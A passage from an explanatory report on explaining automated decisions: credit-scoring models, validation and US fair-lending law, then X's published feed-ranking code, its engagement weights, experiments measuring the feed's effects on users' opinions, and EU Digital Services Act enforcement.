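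Broader comparisons partly support her view. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues reported testing additive models against widely used opaque ones on 20 tabular datasets and finding no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The pneumonia results were similar.

The evidence from credit is less favourable to the simplest models. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that several methods that combine many models beat logistic regression, the industry's standard. Opaque methods have also improved. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, which outperformed carefully tuned tree-based methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Neither result refutes Rudin, because modern additive models are stronger competitors than logistic regression, but she can't rely on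 comparisons from 2018 alone.

Small differences between models can also be worth money. If a better model cut the default rate from 5% to 4.9%, a lender with 100,000 loans would have 100 fewer defaults. Rudin acknowledges that building a good readable model can take more expertise and effort. A lender should at least try, since it can't know how much performance, if any, it would lose with a readable model until it has compared one with a less readable model on its own data.

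A readable model removes doubts about whether an explanation is faithful to it, but a lender must still choose a comparison group. The two-input lending model is as readable as any, yet three reasonable methods gave different explanations of it. Because the model is readable, a regulator, or an applicant who saw the table of scores, could see exactly why the explanations differed.

### The separate duty to test the model

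US bank regulators approach the same models through their performance. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) set out the approach in supervisory guidance in 2011, known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge it, and they described three parts of validation:

- reviewing the model's design, including the evidence for its method and its choice of variables
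- monitoring it in use, to check that it still suits the bank's customers and products
- comparing its predictions with what happened, on data from outside the period used to build it

In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that they need not validate models every year and could tailor validation to their own risks. The 2011 text is therefore better evidence of how validation works than of what each bank must now do.

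Validation protects the bank from bad predictions, while the notice tells one applicant why the bank refused them, so neither can replace the other. If a credit bureau has mixed up two people with the same name, a model that predicts defaults very well across 100,000 borrowers may still refuse one of the two because of the other's debts. An accurate list of reasons would reveal the mistake to the applicant, but the model's average accuracy would not. Conversely, a lender that scored people by the age of their cars could give accurate reasons for its decisions even if car age did not predict default.

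Regulation B lets lenders score an applicant's age only if they develop and validate the scoring system by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. Even then, they may not count old age against an applicant.

Validation also has a limitation similar to the asthma problem, because a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. It therefore has little data on refused applicants, who are the people entitled to reasons. If a model wrongly treats some group as risky and the bank never lends to them, the bank will have no repayment data to correct the error. Some lenders test for this by approving a small random sample of applicants they would normally refuse.

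### What applicants can use the reasons for

Congress wanted the notices to help people correct mistakes, teach them about credit and discourage discrimination. European law adds a right to contest the decision. These uses call for different kinds of explanation.

Correcting an error requires the least explanation. The applicant needs to see the data the lender used, and a short list of reasons shows where to look first. The lender can find out whether an error mattered by correcting it and running the model again, which is a causal test of the system that doesn't require an account of how it works.

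To contest a credit decision, an applicant has to know what the lender actually did. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must be good enough to let people contest a decision. A faithful causal explanation of the one decision is usually sufficient. But if the applicant objects that a factor should not count at all, the dispute depends on whether that factor predicts default, and the lender needs performance statistics to answer.

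Applicants who want to improve their chances need the most information. They need a causal explanation of the system, to know what would raise their score, and one of their own circumstances, to know what they can change without making something else worse. The lender also needs to know whether those changes make applicants more likely to repay. Paying off a card might raise the score without affecting repayment, in which case advising applicants to do it helps them get credit but makes the score less accurate. Checking this requires a causal explanation of the domain, meaning what makes people default. A notice that gives "length of residence" as a reason doesn't provide any of these explanations.

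Detecting discrimination depends mainly on statistics. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% from another, and gives every refused applicant the same accurate reason, a short time at their address. No single refusal letter would reveal the disparity. Someone has to compare refusal rates across the groups, then test whether time at an address predicts default well enough to justify the gap and whether another model could predict default as well with a smaller gap. Reasons still help a little, because they can show that a lender is using a factor it should not, and having to state them may deter some lenders from doing so.

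Such comparisons now matter less in law. Until 2026, Regulation B allowed claims that a neutral policy was discriminatory because of its effects. The CFPB removed this "effects test" in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment*. The new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for characteristics such as race, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people, as Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* explains. A causal explanation of the system could show that time at an address was acting as a proxy for race, but it would not show that anyone intended this, and with a learned model, perhaps nobody did.

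Housing and community groups sued over the rule in May 2026, together with two companies that test credit models for bias. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Written arguments in the first case continue until 12 January 2027. Unless a court sets the rule aside, a gap in refusal rates will no longer be enough to establish a violation of ECOA, even if the gap is large and the lender's justification is weak.

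## The X feed: published code and measured effects

X, called Twitter until July 2023, has published more of its ranking code than any other large social network, and outside researchers have run experiments on its feed with thousands of users. A borrower who is refused a loan wants the reason for one decision, but critics of feeds worry mostly about how the many small decisions made for each user every day combine to affect what people believe and how they feel about one another. Researchers can learn little about these effects from the code, so the best evidence comes from the experiments.

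### How the feed chooses posts

Users of X write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A recommender system chooses which posts to show each user. It gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user would respond to each, combines the predictions into a score, and filters out posts the user should not see.

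The code that X released in 2026 follows this pattern. As X (2026) describes it, one component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, called Phoenix, searches the rest of the site by turning the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and looking for close matches. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. Phoenix then estimates the probability *P* that this user will like, reply to, repost or report each remaining post, among other actions, and the system computes

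score = Σ weight(action) × *P*(action)

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial guide to the August 2026 code, describes a system that starts with a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35 in the finished feed. The system keeps 15 extra because a final check removes some posts for spam, violence or similar problems.

People at X choose the weights. Social Media Today lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −31 for blocking the author and −234 for reporting the post. The table applies four of these weights to invented probabilities for two posts, a picture from a photographer the user follows and a political post by a stranger.

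| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Points | Political post: probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.04% | −0.094 |
| Total | | | 0.147 | | 0.266 |

The system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which lowers the political post's score to 0.200. The post still ranks above the photograph, although the user is five times as likely to like the photograph. If the chance of a report were 8 in 10,000 instead of 4, the political post's score would drop to 0.130 and it would rank below the photograph.

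The weights in the August code multiply predictions about one viewer, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The large negative weight on reports partly makes up for how rare they are.

### From hand-built signals to a transformer

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023. One researcher told Engadget that this older system added up the actual numbers of likes and shares. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which studies free speech, instead describes a formula like today's, in which learned models predict the probabilities. No major platform had published such a formula before.

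The bigger change is to the models' inputs. According to the newsletter helloai, the old system used hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are quantities that engineers chose to calculate because they thought them relevant. The new system gives a transformer the sequence of the user's likes, replies and shares. The transformer is adapted from the language model Grok, and it learns during training what matters in that sequence. X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

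The August code still contains quite a few rules that people wrote. After the weighted sum, it cuts the score of an author's second post to 62.5% and the third to about 44%, so that one account doesn't fill the feed. It also raises the scores of some little-seen posts by small accounts and replaces posts that are too similar to one another. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post can rise from 5 to 20. If the photographer in the example followed the user back, the photograph would score 0.297 and come first.

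Anyone can read these rules and work out their effect on a score, but the predictions are harder to explain. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that more of the decision now happens inside networks that X's own engineers don't understand. Researchers have traced only parts of the computation in transformers like X's.

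Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, which would make a single score easier to explain. X could delete one old like from a user's history, run the model again and see how much a given post's score changed. The post's place in the feed would still depend on the other candidates.

### What readers of the code still cannot tell

The 2023 release left out the training data and the trained model's weights. Twitter said it was withholding them for safety and privacy, in a statement quoted in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm*. The January 2026 release also left them out, and X had removed the weights on likes, replies and other actions, citing security. In May, X added a small, two-layer trained version of Phoenix. It published the action weights on 13 August, in a release 10 to 15 times as large as the earlier ones.

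Outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix themselves before that release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This is good evidence that the published code works but weak evidence about what the live feed shows people, because a model trained on different data learns different preferences. Kumari explains in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. The company says publishing them would help spammers.

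Published settings can also go out of date without anyone outside X noticing. *Engagement Weight Calculator* points out that X could change the 2023 weights without releasing new code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in July 2026 that third parties would check whether the running system matches the public code.

Even with the complete code and settings, a reader could not work out a post's reach from its score. The 2023 code raised the scores of paying subscribers' posts, but the Knight Institute warned that the gain in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold. The gain depended on the user, the post and how people reacted once they saw it. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and it would have needed to run an experiment to measure it.

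This limit applies to Amnesty International's (2025) assessment of X's part in the racist riots in Britain in 2024, which studied the public code. The code shows which kinds of post X ranks higher. Finding out how many more people saw false claims about the attacker because of the ranking would require knowing what the same people would have seen without it.

X now lets some users download a list of labels that may have limited the visibility of their posts in the past month. The tool began as a pilot for randomly chosen accounts at least a year old. The list is probably more useful than the code to someone who suspects that X is hiding their posts.

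### What the company's own tests measure

Platforms compare versions of a feed with A/B tests, which assign users to each version at random. Few fields can measure effects this precisely. Suppose daily use averages 30 minutes, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much users vary) of 40 minutes, and each version goes to a million people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the versions would extend only about 7 seconds either side of the estimate. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than that can be attributed to the feed.

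In Twitter's tests, its engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. There is little reason to doubt this result, but the company chose time spent as the outcome, and that doesn't show whether people stayed because they were enjoying themselves or because they were angry. The sepsis alert's accuracy over whole hospital stays had a similar weakness.

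### What users say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American users. In February 2023, they installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-based feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

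| Engagement feed compared with chronological feed | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

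If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average tweet in the engagement feed expressed more anger than about 68% of tweets in the other feed. Users barely preferred the engagement feed overall, and they liked its political tweets less. Milli and colleagues preregistered these comparisons, and the results hold after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

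The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and people rating twenty tweets for a survey may react differently from people scrolling past them. The audit also covers only one moment, so it can't show whether the change in how people felt about their opponents lasted.

Ranking by what users say they want has its own drawback. When the researchers reordered each person's tweets by these answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. This analysis was exploratory and had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, so a platform with thousands to choose from might do better.

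Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar mismatch a year and a half later. They asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or concern for nature, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts on those users' feeds. Users tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted among those accounts' posts correlated negatively with the user's own (−0.15). This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

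### Turning the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether the feed changes what people think, which neither audit shows. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of those who started, 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of starting and stopping use of the algorithm.

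| Difference from people who kept their old feed, in percentage points | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Share Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

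All of the differences in the first column, and none in the second, are statistically significant. The estimates for turning the algorithm on are rough because they come from about 1,200 people; the interval for the Trump question, for example, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The comparison for turning the algorithm off included three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain why turning it off had no significant effect.

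Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the result. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one. People new to the algorithm started to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feed. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it.

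The data on follows support this account, but they don't rule out that users who had chosen the chronological feed themselves simply react differently to the algorithm. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits such as a wish for control.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but the researchers found no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms don't matter much politically.

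The Meta and X results conflict less than they seem to. Meta's users already had the algorithm, so the study measured only the effect of removing it, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from removal on X. Neither study found a change in affective polarisation, or how much people dislike the other party. The X experiment found effects on opinions about current events, which probably shift more easily in a few weeks than party loyalty does.

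The platforms and dates also differ. X had more political content than most networks, a new owner, and an algorithm that favoured one side. Nobody has published a comparable test of turning on Facebook's algorithm for people who had never used it, so it is unclear how far the X result applies to Facebook.

A third type of experiment did change polarisation. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported using a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension moved up or down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy. Feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when volunteers saw less of this content, and cooled by about the same amount when they saw more.

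Switching to a chronological feed changes many things, including how much news and entertainment people see, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi's team changed only one aspect of the feed, which may be why they found an effect where the broader experiments did not. Their experiment lasted only ten days, and the effect may fade over time.

All of these studies changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's unchanged. If the ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may learn to write more of them, and those posts then reach people on the chronological feed too. An experiment that compares the two feeds would not measure this effect.

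### Knowing the effect without knowing the reason

Gauthier and colleagues established, without any access to the model, that X's algorithm changed people's opinions. They can't say why it put a particular post in a particular person's feed, but they didn't need to know that to measure the effect. Someone who had only the code could explain the placement but couldn't establish the effect on opinions. The published weights apply to replies, reports and other actions, not to political views, so nobody could have predicted the conservative tilt by reading them.

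Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause the tilt. Users mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but Democrats in particular tended to reply to posts that clashed with theirs. The 2023 weight on a predicted reply was 27 times the weight on a like, so arguing with a post could lead the feed to show more posts like it. This explanation is plausible but poorly tested, since only about 65 of the 961 actions the researchers recorded were replies.

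X could test whether the reply weight contributes to the tilt by lowering that weight for a random sample of users and measuring whether the tilt shrinks. This would give a causal explanation of the system without requiring anyone to trace the computation through the transformer. Outsiders can't run this test on the live feed, though they can try something similar by reordering posts in a browser.

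The experiments also tested a system that X has since replaced. The seven-week study took place in 2023 and appeared in February 2026, a month after X published code for the new transformer. The weights have changed too, and a reply now counts ten times as much as a like. The findings are still good evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to learn what the current feed does.

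### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act covers both the ranking and its effects. Platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and why they matter. This requires much less disclosure than X has made by publishing its code. A short list of predicted actions, with the reasons for favouring some of them, might be enough to comply.

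Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess every year the risks their services pose, including those to elections, public health, fundamental rights and children, and take steps to reduce them. The assessment must cover their recommender systems. They must pay for an independent audit, offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and give qualified researchers access to data.

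The risk assessment calls for evidence like the experiments above, because a company could publish every line of code and still not know whether its feed makes people more hostile. Only the company can test this on millions of users, and it has an obvious incentive not to investigate thoroughly.

### Enforcement against X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the three violations. X's blue tick misled users about whose identity the company had checked, its archive of advertisements didn't work properly, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The Commission also noted in its decision that paying subscribers' replies get more visibility, but it did not fine X for how the feed ranks posts.

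In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to address its breaches of EU digital rules. X agreed to give eligible researchers free and timely access to public data and to remove the terms that forbid them from collecting it themselves (Pala, 2026, *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*). A board of national regulators had called the original plan "overall inadequate". X has six months, until about January 2027, to carry out the accepted plan and must then submit an independent audit.

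The Commission has gone further with TikTok. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender breaches the Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The case concerns the feed's effects on people, and TikTok can still contest the finding. In January 2026 the Commission also widened an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender, including the move to a Grok-based model.

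Better access to public data would help researchers repeat audits like that of Milli and colleagues, who relied on Twitter's data service for the chronological tweets, but it would not let them assign people to a feed. Gauthier and colleagues could assign people only because X offered both feeds and the researchers could pay participants to stay on one. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer an alternative to the personalised feed, so researchers could try the same experiment in Europe on X, TikTok or Instagram without asking the company.
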